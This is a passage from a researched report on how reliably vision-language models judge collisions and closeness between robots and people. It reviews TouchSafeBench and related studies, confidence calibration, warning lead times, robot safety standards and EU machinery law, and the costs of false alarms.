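Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three answers, so each answer counts equally. A monitor that answered "safe" for all 450 clips would be right 33% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 17%, because its F1 would be 50% for "safe" and 0% for both kinds of collision. Random guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 33%.

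The best model result on the first question was 56.2%, from GPT-5.5 with two extra cameras. The best on the second was 51.2%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. A human expert with the extra cameras scored 74.1% on the first question and 75.3% on the second.

The expert's lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller with the two standard cameras, at 58.3% to 50.9% on the first question, so part of the difficulty lies in what the cameras show. The human figures come from one person, who used the two camera set-ups in a fixed order and may have improved with practice.

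### Missed contact and false warnings

The table shows how often the models were right for each type of clip, averaged over models and types of input image.

| What the clip shows | Question about the present | Question about the next moments |
|---|---|---|
| No event nearby | 76% | 39% |
| Near miss with the person | 79% | 44% |
| Period after hitting the surroundings | not used | 47% |
| Collision with the person | 39% | 57% |
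| Collision with the surroundings | 21% | 34% |

When asked what was happening now, the models recognised most safe clips but only 39% of contacts with the person. When asked what would happen next, they recognised more of the coming collisions but also warned about more than half of the harmless clips. Making the models more or less cautious overall wouldn't fix both problems.

Contact with walls and furniture was the hardest to recognise, with an average accuracy of 21%. Some of the errors come from the scoring, because 22 of the 150 clips also showed contact with the person, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always chose contact with the person for those clips. Removing them would raise the average accuracy to about 25% at most. Collisions with walls and furniture can also hurt people nearby, for example when a robot hits a shelf and knocks something onto them.

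The models' written explanations suggest how some mistakes arose. When a wall filled the arm camera's picture, a model reasoned that the robot's body was behind the camera and so clear of the wall. In other clips, models recognised contact only if they could see a surface bend or two objects overlap, which these cameras rarely show. In about half of the errors on upcoming collisions with the surroundings, the models warned about the person instead.

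Models also treated closeness as collision, reporting danger when a person appeared large in the picture, even if that person was standing still or outside the robot's path. This mistake is easy to make because the camera sits at the front of the arm, so someone can be close to the lens but clear of the robot's body. Models' written explanations don't necessarily reflect how they reached their answers, but this explanation is consistent with the many false warnings.

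### Depth images and extra cameras

Depth images, which record the distance from the camera to each visible surface, did not solve the problem. Replacing ordinary pictures with depth images lowered GPT-5.5's macro-F1 on the first question from 50.9% to 38.3%, and giving it both kinds left the score almost unchanged at 51.4%. On the second question, the best result came from depth images that used colours to show distance, but they raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score only from 48.0% to 51.2%, which is within the margin of error of about five points.

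Wang and colleagues explain that distance from the camera differs from distance from the robot's body. Converting one to the other requires knowing where the camera is and how far the body extends around it. The prompt gave the robot's dimensions and roughly described the camera's position, but the models received no data on the robot's posture. Conventional software can do this geometry if it has the camera's exact position. The study doesn't compare the VLMs with such software, so it can't show whether they add anything to what the software can do.

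Adding two cameras, one following the robot from above and one following the person, improved two of the three models' scores on the first question. GPT-5.5 rose from 50.9% to 56.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 46.8% to 51.2%, while Gemini Robotics-ER fell from 49.6% to 46.3%. The improvement was largest for contact with the person, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 score rose from 50% to 68%. In a real home, someone would have to install cameras to get these views.

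Giving the models a map that shows the paths of the robot and the person from above sharply reduced false warnings, but the models could no longer recognise contact well, and Gemini Robotics-ER's macro-F1 on the first question dropped to 24.2%. A system that can draw this map already knows where the robot and the person are, so it can calculate the distance between them without a VLM.

### Near misses

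In the near-miss clips, the robot and the person are less than 1.5 metres apart but don't touch within the next second. People who share a room with a robot will often be this close to it, so a useful monitor must not warn of a collision in these cases. With the two standard cameras and ordinary pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro warned of a collision in 64% of the near misses, Gemini Robotics-ER in 34% and the human expert in 47%. With the extra cameras, the expert's rate fell to 22%, but that seems to be 4 of only 18 clips.

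The published rate of 77.3% for GPT-5.5 can't be a share of the 50 near misses, because any such share would be a multiple of 2%. It equals 116 of 150, so it probably covers all the harmless clips. Several other rates for this model have the same problem, which makes comparisons with the Gemini rates unreliable.

Gemini Robotics-ER seems to have had a lower false-alarm rate because it warned less often in general, rather than because it understood the situations better. Its F1 score for recognising a coming collision with the person was 42%, compared with 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With coloured depth images, its false-alarm rate fell to 14%, but its F1 score for these collisions also fell, to 38%.

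Changing the prompt did little to improve GPT-5.5's accuracy. The researchers reworded it, swapped the answer letters and asked for a single letter without explanation, but no version raised accuracy by more than 3.3 percentage points on a subset of 120 clips per question. The single-letter version, which would suit a robot that needs quick answers, lowered accuracy on the first question by 5.8 points.

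### A check on real recordings

To find out whether the simulation caused the errors, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on 100 clips from THÖR-MAGNI, a set of recordings of people walking around a wheeled robot. The recordings contain no collisions, so the model had to decide whether the robot was within one metre of the person wearing the camera, or was about to be. Motion capture provided the true distances.

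GPT-5.5 answered the question about the present correctly in 52% of 50 clips, which is no better than chance. It raised an alarm on 10 of the 12 clips in which the robot came within 1.5 metres but not within one. Its answers were consistent with its own distance estimates in 49 of the 50 clips, so it applied the one-metre rule correctly to wrong distances. It estimated that the robot was within one metre in 6 of 20 images in which the robot was more than two metres away.

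GPT-5.5 did better on the question about the near future, answering 66% correctly. The images for that question were half a second apart instead of a tenth, which made the robot's approach easier to see. But GPT-5.5 predicted a near-collision in 8 of 13 clips in which the robot stayed far away. In many of these, the robot was out of the picture, and the model seems to have treated an unseen robot as approaching.

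The researchers conclude that the failures carry over to real recordings. The recordings support this for poor judgement of distance, at least for GPT-5.5 and a camera worn on a person's head. They can't show whether the model also misses contact, because nothing in them touches. In the simulation, the models correctly called 79% of near misses safe when asked about contact. On the real clips, GPT-5.5 did so for only 2 of 12, but it was asked about distance.

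### Whether confidence reveals the mistakes

TouchSafeBench's main tests measure errors but don't examine whether a confidence signal could have flagged them. A side experiment gives a partial answer, because GPT-5.5 answered each question three times per clip, with 120 clips per question. On the first question, all three answers agreed for 100 clips, but the most common answer was right for only 53 of the 120. Even if all 53 were among those 100, the model gave the same wrong answer three times for at least 47 clips. On the second question, it did so for at least 42 of the 102 clips where all three answers agreed.

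On the first question, a robot that trusted GPT-5.5 whenever its three answers agreed would therefore be wrong in at least 47% of those cases. Du and colleagues found similar overconfidence when they used agreement to predict kitchen actions. Agreement could still be somewhat higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but three repetitions are too few to measure this well.

Farooq and colleagues directly measured the confidence of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, on recordings of mobile robots. The recordings contain 34,912 frames from three datasets: HuRoN, with a robot moving among people indoors; CrowdBot, with a robot in outdoor crowds; and indoor runs of TIAGo, a PAL Robotics robot. For each frame, a model received the latest 2 to 32 camera images and chose "safe", "potentially unsafe" or "unsafe". In half of the 96 settings,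 it also received the robot's speed and laser measurements of obstacle distances.

The correct label for a frame is "unsafe" if the nearest person or obstacle is closer than the dataset's threshold, which ranges from 0.35 to 0.6 metres, or if the HuRoN robot's bumper registers contact. Of all frames, 1,419 (4%) are unsafe. No model recognised more than 15 of them (1.06%) in any setting.

This is a very poor result, but the prompt may account for part of it. It described an unsafe state as contact, extreme closeness or an unavoidable collision, without giving the distances that defined the labels. A model shown a pedestrian half a metre away could reasonably answer "potentially unsafe". Farooq and colleagues suggest that blurred or blocked images at the moment of contact may also have made these frames harder to classify.

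The failure is hard to see from overall accuracy, because Qwen's 73.4%, the highest reached, is only 1.8 percentage points above what a monitor would score by always answering "safe". Macro-F1 separates the two better, at 44.9% for Qwen in its best setting and about 28% for the always-"safe" monitor.

The researchers used the probability of the chosen answer, among other measures, as a confidence signal. They correlated this probability with correctness, so a positive correlation means right answers tend to have higher confidence.

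| Model | Correlation, camera images only | Correlation, with speed and distance data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.29 to 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.34 |
| LLaVA | 0.06 to 0.29 | 0.09 to 0.25 |
| InternVL | −0.52 to −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.13 |

If confidence followed bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, Qwen's values with camera images would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.7. InternVL's −0.52 would correspond to about 0.2, far worse than chance. A gate that accepted only InternVL's most confident answers would then tend to accept the wrong ones.

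A developer can't simply reverse InternVL's signal, because its direction changed with the input. The strongly negative values, from −0.47 to −0.52, occurred when the model received 26 to 32 camera images. With the same number of images plus speed and distance data, the correlation was slightly positive. The developer would have to recheck the direction after every change to the input.

Qwen's positive correlation also does not show whether its confidence is low on unsafe frames, the most important case, because the published correlations combine all three safety states. Most frames are safe, and Qwen labelled most of them correctly, so its confidence may mainly reflect how easy those frames are. With 32 camera images and no other data, it recognised none of the unsafe frames, so a robot would need its confidence to be low on them.

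### Warnings that come in time

For a robot that has to stop, recognising danger at the moment it arises is too late. Farooq and colleagues therefore treated the answer "potentially unsafe" as a warning and measured how long it came before each of 86 unsafe events. This lead time is

T_lead = t_unsafe − t_warning

The robot needs enough time to react and brake, plus a safety margin:

T_required = T_reaction + v / a + T_margin

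Here v is the robot's speed, and a is how quickly it slows down when braking. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second and slows by 1 metre per second every second, so it takes one second to stop. If its reaction time and margin are half a second each, it needs a warning at least two seconds ahead.

A warning that comes after this point but before the event counts as too late. The researchers also limited how early a usable warning could come, because a warning a minute ahead has little to do with a particular event. They set the limit at A seconds before the last useful moment and varied A from 1 to 5. With A = 5, the robot in the example would need the warning between seven and two seconds before the event. The paper doesn't give its values for reaction time, braking and margin, so readers can't check how much the results depend on them.

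The table shows results for five of the 24 settings in this test, with A = 5. Warning coverage is the share of events that had at least one warning at any time beforehand.

| Model and input | Usable | Too early | Too late | Missed | Warning coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 images | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 | 92% |
| InternVL, 6 images | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 | 98% |
| InternVL, 30 images and sensor data | 17 | 51 | 16 | 2 | 98% |
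| Qwen, 6 images and sensor data | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 | 91% |
| Qwen, 32 images and sensor data | 14 | 42 | 10 | 20 | 77% |

At best, warnings covered 84 of 86 events, but most warnings came too early, and no setting produced more than 19 usable ones. With the strictest limit, A = 1, the maximum was 9.

Counting these warnings as too early may understate how useful some of them were. The paper doesn't specify which warning sets the lead time when a model gives several before one event. If the first one does, a model that warned continuously from ten seconds before an event until the event itself would count as too early, even though it was still warning when the robot needed to brake. A robot could also use an early warning to slow down, though its task would then take longer.

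### Alarms when nothing is wrong

A monitor can achieve high warning coverage by warning too often. One that labelled every frame "potentially unsafe" would have 100% coverage as long as each recording started before its first event. Judging the 98% therefore requires knowing how often the same model warned in safe periods, but Farooq and colleagues don't report an alarm rate for the settings in the warning test.

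The paper's other figures imply that InternVL with six images raised some kind of alarm for at least 24% of safe frames. Its accuracy was 54.29%, so it labelled about 15,958 frames wrongly. Only 9,916 frames were potentially unsafe or unsafe, so even if the model got all of those wrong, the other 6,042 errors must have been false alarms on safe frames.

The true share is probably much higher, because the 24% figure holds only if the model never recognised a potentially unsafe frame. The model's macro-F1 of 35.9% is consistent with a share of nearly half if it seldom answered "unsafe".

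Chance alone can produce impressive coverage at such rates. If a monitor flagged a random 24% of frames, the probability of at least one warning in the 14 frames before an event would be

1 − 0.76¹⁴ = 0.98

This calculation shows that 98% warning coverage is weak evidence that a model recognises approaching danger. It doesn't describe InternVL exactly, because successive frames look alike and a real model's warnings therefore come in clusters.

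Qwen was more selective. With 32 images and sensor data, it flagged about 15% of the safe frames, a figure calculated here from its accuracy and its recall of potentially unsafe frames. In that setting, it missed 20 of the 86 events, while InternVL missed 2. At least part of InternVL's advantage therefore seems to come from warning more readily. Choosing between them requires weighing missed events against needless stops.

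Panpatil and colleagues found the same problem when they added misleading signs to their scenes. The signs misled some models, which missed up to a third of the hazards. Other models seemed to resist the signs, but often intervened in safe scenes too. Comparison scenes with truthful signs showed that a model can seem resistant because it raises alarms whether or not there is a hazard.

### Frontier models and small models

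TouchSafeBench tests large commercial models without measuring their confidence, while Farooq and colleagues measure confidence on small open models. Together, the data don't show that the large models recognise danger better than the small ones, or that their confidence is just as unreliable.

The best macro-F1 scores, 56% and 45%, aren't comparable because the tests define danger differently. Farooq and colleagues count it as unsafe when a HuRoN robot passes 55 centimetres from someone without touching them. In TouchSafeBench, the same encounter would be a near miss, and the correct answer would be "safe". Treating closeness as danger would therefore raise a model's score on Farooq and colleagues' test but lower it on TouchSafeBench. Dangerous cases are also much more common in TouchSafeBench, where two-thirds of the clips contain collisions, than in the navigation frames, 4% of which show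 unsafe states.

The small models are easier to study because researchers can read their token probabilities, which Poelitz and colleagues couldn't obtain for GPT-5.5. The three repeated runs suggest that agreement between GPT-5.5's answers is a poor guide to contact, but they don't show how well a stated confidence would work. Neither Gemini model was run repeatedly. InternVL's reversed signal is a reason to test each model separately, but it isn't evidence about larger models.

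Neither study let a model control a robot. Farooq and colleagues replayed recordings, so a warning could not slow the robot and prevent the event. Their labels include obstacles as well as people, and most mark closeness rather than injury. TouchSafeBench records contact with a person, but only in simulation and with a head-mounted camera that few people would wear at home.

Even perfect answers to TouchSafeBench's second question might come too late. The images before a collision with the person were taken 0.67 to 0.17 seconds before contact, but the robot in the braking example needs two seconds. To prevent the collision, the model would have to recognise it from earlier images, in which the evidence is weaker. In the last fraction of a second, the person depends on safety functions that work without a VLM for protection.

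## How misplaced confidence becomes a hazard or a disruption

The argument that a VLM's misplaced confidence endangers people near a robot, or spoils their work, has four premises:

1. The model is often confident and wrong about people.
2. The robot's behaviour depends on that confidence.
3. Nothing downstream of the model catches the error.
4. The uncaught error injures someone or spoils the work.

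For injuries, the premises multiply. Over N decisions, the expected number is

injuries = N × P(confident error) × P(uncaught) × P(injury)

where each probability applies only to the cases that the previous one leaves over. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 decisions, a tenth of them are confident errors, other systems miss 1% of those, and a tenth of the missed errors injure someone. The expected number of injuries is then 0.1. If the other systems miss 20% instead, it is 2. To make up for that, the model would have to cut its confident errors from 10% of decisions to 0.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a calibration result alone can't settle how dangerous a robot is.

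### Confident errors and what the robot does with them

There is good evidence that the models tested often make confident errors when confidence is read from their raw signals. Models often repeated the same wrong answer, both about a person's next kitchen action and about contact with the robot. But the size of the problem varies between models, and developers may be able to reduce it, since recalibration removed most of a small network's overconfidence on kitchen data.

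There is less evidence that confidence drives behaviour. A robot that doesn't check the model's confidence before acting will follow the model's best guess regardless, so only accuracy matters. Misplaced confidence adds danger when software uses the confidence score, for example to decide whether to act, whether to ask, or how much distance to keep. It can also lead a person to accept a wrong action because the message was worded confidently.

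Moghaddam and Alipour found that researchers mostly evaluate the sensing of people "open-loop", scoring the estimates for accuracy without testing what a system does with them. An ECE of 0.6 on recorded video therefore can't be converted into a rate of wrong movements, because that rate also depends on the gate, the fallback and everything else between the model's answer and the motors.

### Safety functions that don't use the model

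ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Its second part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers complete installations, including the tool and the workpieces. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) is the identical British edition. Both avoid the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be validated as collaborative. For example, a slow arm may be acceptable when it holds a sponge but not when it holds a scalpel.

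Speed and separation monitoring is meant to stop a moving robot before it reaches anyone. A sensor such as a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops if this falls below a minimum. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, T_r is the system's reaction time, T_s is the time the robot needs to stop, B is its braking distance, and C is a margin for measurement error. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, a braking distance of 0.15 metres and a margin of 0.2 metres, S is 1.09 metres. The formula has no term for the person's intention, so a wrong prediction about the fridge can't change S.

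Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle enough not to injure. Designers treat quasi-static contact, where a hand is clamped against a table, separately from transient contact, where the hand is bumped briefly and can move away. They can limit motor force, reduce the moving mass or lower the speed. Halving the speed cuts the impact energy to a quarter.

A protective stop halts the robot automatically when a safety function detects a problem, whereas an emergency stop normally requires a person to press a button. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, emergency stops are a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

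The best argument that these functions contain a VLM's errors is that they limit the robot's movement whatever the reason for it. Engineers set the limits so that even the worst movement the planner could choose is acceptable. Even if the VLM were wrong in 97% of its predictions, as Du and colleagues found on EPIC-KITCHENS-100, the person would meet either a stationary robot or a light push. The Machinery Regulation also requires a protective device to stop the moving parts, or keep them from starting, if one of the device's own components is missing or fails. A VLM has no comparable behaviour, because it can produce a fluent answer from a picture in which it recognises nothing.

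### When containment weakens

This argument assumes that the VLM has no influence on the safety functions. If a designer replaces the assumed walking speed with the model's forecast, the model's errors can affect those functions. In the example above, a confident forecast that the person will move at only 0.2 metres per second reduces the minimum distance from 1.09 to 0.53 metres. The robot would then start braking too late if the person stepped forward.

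The safety sensor should also fail for different reasons than the VLM does. If both rely on ordinary cameras, both may miss a person in the dark. A laser scanner supplies its own light, so it is much less likely to fail when the VLM does.

Limits on a robot's force don't always limit the force on a person. If a robot pushes a fridge door with 50 newtons at a point 60 centimetres from the hinge, a hand trapped 10 centimetres from the hinge feels about 300 newtons, because the door acts as a lever. A careful risk assessment would find this hazard. BSI describes the unit of assessment as the whole application, including the workpieces and the task program. However, developers use VLMs so that a robot can take on tasks and objects that nobody listed in advance, and an engineer can't assess a door that the robot first encounters after installation.

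The functions also respond late by design. TouchSafeBench (Wang et al.) states that they rely mainly on local sensing and control limits and don't judge whether a scene is becoming unsafe. This may be enough for collisions, provided the robot can always stop in time. Other hazards may not push any distance or force past a limit.

### Where the standards and the law apply

ISO 10218 is written for workplaces with trained adults. It excludes household products, such as a robot in a home kitchen, as well as service robots the public can access and robots for medical or healthcare use. Even in workplaces, it does not cover the hazards created by the movement of a mobile platform carrying a robot arm, although many of the robots that developers want to control with VLMs are built this way. It covers laboratory automation but not the hazards of handling acids.

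ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), known as ISO/TS 15066, supplied the detailed guidance for robots that share a space with people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 now includes most of its requirements. ISO/TS 15066 is still published, but ISO has marked it for revision. ISS's *ISO/TS 15066:2016* (2016), the catalogue entry of Serbia's standards institute, dates that decision to 26 June 2025 and lists the follow-on project as abandoned. A developer should therefore start from the 2025 standard. ISO/TS 15066 doesn't apply to non-industrial robots either, although ISO says its principles can be useful for them.

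In the European Union, the Machinery Directive of 2006 still applies. The Machinery Regulation will replace it on 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. Some sources give 14 January, the date before a correction listed by the consultancy IBF Solutions. The regulation specifically mentions shared spaces. It requires manufacturers to adapt protection against moving parts to people who work near a machine as well as those who interact with it, and it includes psychological stress among the risks.

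The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an opinion piece, argues that this leaves a gap of about two years. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI system fails to recognise a worker and never triggers the emergency brake.

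The gap matters less when a VLM only plans tasks and the robot still relies on conventional safety functions for protection, since the general rules on stops, moving parts and falling objects apply whichever software chose the movement. It matters more when the AI itself provides the protection, as in the forklift. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to check the conformity of safety components that use machine learning, have fully or partly self-evolving behaviour and ensure safety functions. A VLM whose weights stay fixed after installation may not count as self-evolving, so a manufacturer would have to clarify this before using one as a collision monitor.

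The 2026 regulation also defines which AI systems are safety components. A system sold only for convenience or user assistance is not one, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is. A manufacturer who calls its VLM a convenience feature therefore needs to show that other functions keep its errors from causing harm. If they don't, a wrong answer at the fridge endangers somebody instead of just being a nuisance, and the VLM counts as a safety component whatever the manufacturer calls it.

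### Injuries without a collision

Some errors can injure people even when the robot stays within its limits on speed, distance and force. BSI contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a large box of paper tissues, which is harmless. A force limit does not account for the bolt's temperature. Sharp objects pose a similar problem because injury depends on pressure. A force of 10 newtons is a light press when spread over one square centimetre, but on a blade edge 2 centimetres long and 0.05 millimetres wide it produces 100 times the pressure.

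A robot has to come close to a person to hand over an object, so separation monitoring can't simply keep them apart, and the decision when to let go may depend on the VLM. Suppose a robot holds out a pan of hot water and the VLM indicates with high confidence that the person has gripped the handle, when they are only reaching for it. The robot opens its gripper and the water spills. The arm moved slowly and touched nobody, so nothing triggered a protective stop. Stopping might not have helped anyway, since a robot that freezes with the pan over someone's arm leaves the hazard in place.

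The European Union requires manufacturers to take precautions against falling objects and against injuries from very hot or cold materials. It also forbids machines from dropping what they hold when the power fails. These requirements specify outcomes, but manufacturers still need a technical way to achieve them. For the pan, the robot could measure the pull on its gripper before letting go, or always set hot things down on a surface. Neither method depends on guessing the person's intention correctly.

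People are harder to protect when they rely on an object that the robot moves. For example, a robot might be steadying a stool while a person stands on it. If the person lowers one foot and the VLM predicts with high confidence that they are getting down, the robot could let go to fetch the next item. If the person was only shifting their weight, they could fall. A separation monitor would not prevent this, because it treats a greater distance between the robot and the person as safer. The same problem would arise if a robot put away a clamp that was still holding a workpiece beside a running saw. Force sensors might detect the load on the stool, but someone would need to have anticipated that people would stand on it.

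In care or medicine, a robot that delivers the wrong item may cause an injury hours after it has finished. If it confidently brings the wrong box of tablets, limits on its motion won't prevent the error, because the movement itself was smooth, slow and correct. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, also excludes healthcare. A barcode scan could catch the error because it doesn't rely on the VLM to recognize the box.

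People can catch such errors too if they have something to check. Quartey built a system that turns a spoken instruction into explicit task constraints, which a person can inspect before the robot moves. Another of Quartey's systems predicts the effects of a skill so that the robot can monitor its progress. These checks might reveal that the robot is treating the stool as free. But people are an unreliable final check. In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, participants accepted 30% of the wrong placements even when they could see the board. Moghaddam and Alipour cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks.

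The safety layer on a well-protected industrial arm is likely to catch a VLM error that would cause a collision, but much less likely to catch one where the harm comes from the object, the timing or the purpose of an action. An overall verdict on whether safety layers contain VLM errors would obscure this difference.

### Disruption over a shift

Most uncaught errors injure no one, but they waste time, ruin a workpiece or make someone repeat an instruction, and they can happen many times a day. Safety functions don't reduce this disruption and may even add to it, because every stop that protects a person from a needless movement also interrupts the work.

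In a hypothetical eight-hour shift, a person and a robot pass within 1.5 metres of each other 100 times without touching. A VLM judges each pass once, and the robot stops whenever the model warns of any collision. Each stop takes 15 seconds, including the restart. The warning rates come from the near-miss clips of Wang and colleagues and are assumed to carry over unchanged from simulated homes, which is unlikely.

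| Who judges, and from what | Needless stops | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, two cameras | 64 | 16 minutes |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, two cameras | 34 | 8.5 minutes |
| Human expert, two cameras | 47 | 12 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, map from above | 28 | 7 minutes |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, map from above | 6 | 1.5 minutes |

The map produces the fewest stops, but the models recognised actual contact poorly with it. If the robot stopped only for warnings about the person and ignored those about walls and furniture, the two-camera figures would fall to 30 stops for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20 for Gemini Robotics-ER. Each rate for the models is based on 50 clips, so chance could shift the figures in the first two rows by about 13 stops in either direction.

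A single judgement per pass is also generous to the models. A monitor in use would check repeatedly. If a pass lasts long enough for three checks and the errors are independent, a 34% rate per check becomes

1 − 0.66³ = 0.71

or 71 stops in 100 passes. Errors on successive pictures tend to repeat, so the real figure should lie between 34 and 71.

If the person also gives the robot 20 requests during the shift, it would ask for help with about 17 of them, based on KnowNo's help rate of 86% on simple requests. Together with the 34 to 64 stops, these questions would make 51 to 81 interruptions, or one every six to nine minutes.

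The lost time looks tolerable, since even 16 minutes is only about 3% of the shift. The frequency of interruptions may matter more, because the 15-second estimate excludes the time people need to get back into their task. Gluing two parts together may fail if the robot pauses for even a few seconds. The count also rests on the assumption that a needless stop is always safe.

### Alarms that people stop believing

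Frequent needless stops can become a hazard as well as a disruption, because people learn that a warning usually means nothing. If one in 100 close passes would end in contact and the monitor caught every such case, only about one warning in 35 would be justified at a false-alarm rate of 34%, and about one in 64 at a rate of 64%. The share would be lower still with the models in TouchSafeBench, which on average recognised only 57% of imminent collisions with the person.

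After many false alarms, people respond more slowly or not at all, which automation researchers call the cry-wolf effect. A worker who restarts the robot 34 times a shift without finding anything wrong has good reason to restart it the 35th time without looking. In the earlier experiments on miscalibrated confidence, people who noticed that an AI's confidence was off similarly began to use its predictions too little. Those participants were judging predictions on a screen, so designers can't use the results to estimate how many needless stops a worker beside a robot will tolerate.

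Machinery designers have to plan for people who may want to get around safeguards. The European Union requires that protective devices not be easy to bypass and that they obstruct the view of the work as little as possible. The 2025 standard has separate clauses on muting, which automatically suspends a protective function for part of the work, and overriding, in which a person suspends it deliberately. These provisions do not show how common bypassing is.

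The effect of an override depends on how the designer connected the VLM. If the worker can switch off the VLM's warnings separately, the laser scanner and force limits still work, and the robot is about as safe against collisions as it would be without the model. If the VLM triggers the same protective stop as the scanner, a worker who is tired of false alarms may disable both, which would make the robot more dangerous than it was without the VLM.

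A designer can reduce this risk by having a VLM warning slow the robot down instead of stopping it. Running at half speed for four seconds delays the work by two seconds, so 34 false alarms would waste a little over a minute per shift instead of eight and a half. The slower robot also needs less distance to stop if the scanner detects someone.

### Evidence from robots in use

The studies that come closest to testing the full argument each leave out part of it. Casper used a VLM live on a real robot, but people confirmed every prediction from a distance. The packing experiment by Schömbs and colleagues put people beside a real arm, but no model generated the arm's confidence. TouchSafeBench includes contact with a person, but only in simulation. None of these studies can confirm or rule out the last step, in which a confident VLM error leads to an injury.

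A test could measure that step without hurting anyone. The robot would hand over lukewarm water instead of boiling water, or steady a stool beside a dummy, while the experimenters recorded the model's confidence, the resulting decision, and any safety function that intervened. They could then estimate each probability in the formula separately and check whether the other layers also miss the errors that pass the gate.

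Incident reports from ordinary use could eventually supply the same information, but only if they include what the model received and returned. A report that a robot released a pan too early doesn't show whether the VLM was confident, the gate had a poor threshold, or the gripper failed. In Social Europe's forklift scenario, the driver has no record showing whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The European Union wants to carry over requirements from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, including automatic logs, monitoring of products after sale and reports of serious incidents. These requirements will cover only AI systems that the law classifies as high-risk, so a VLM that counts as a convenience feature could cause a spill without leaving such a record.
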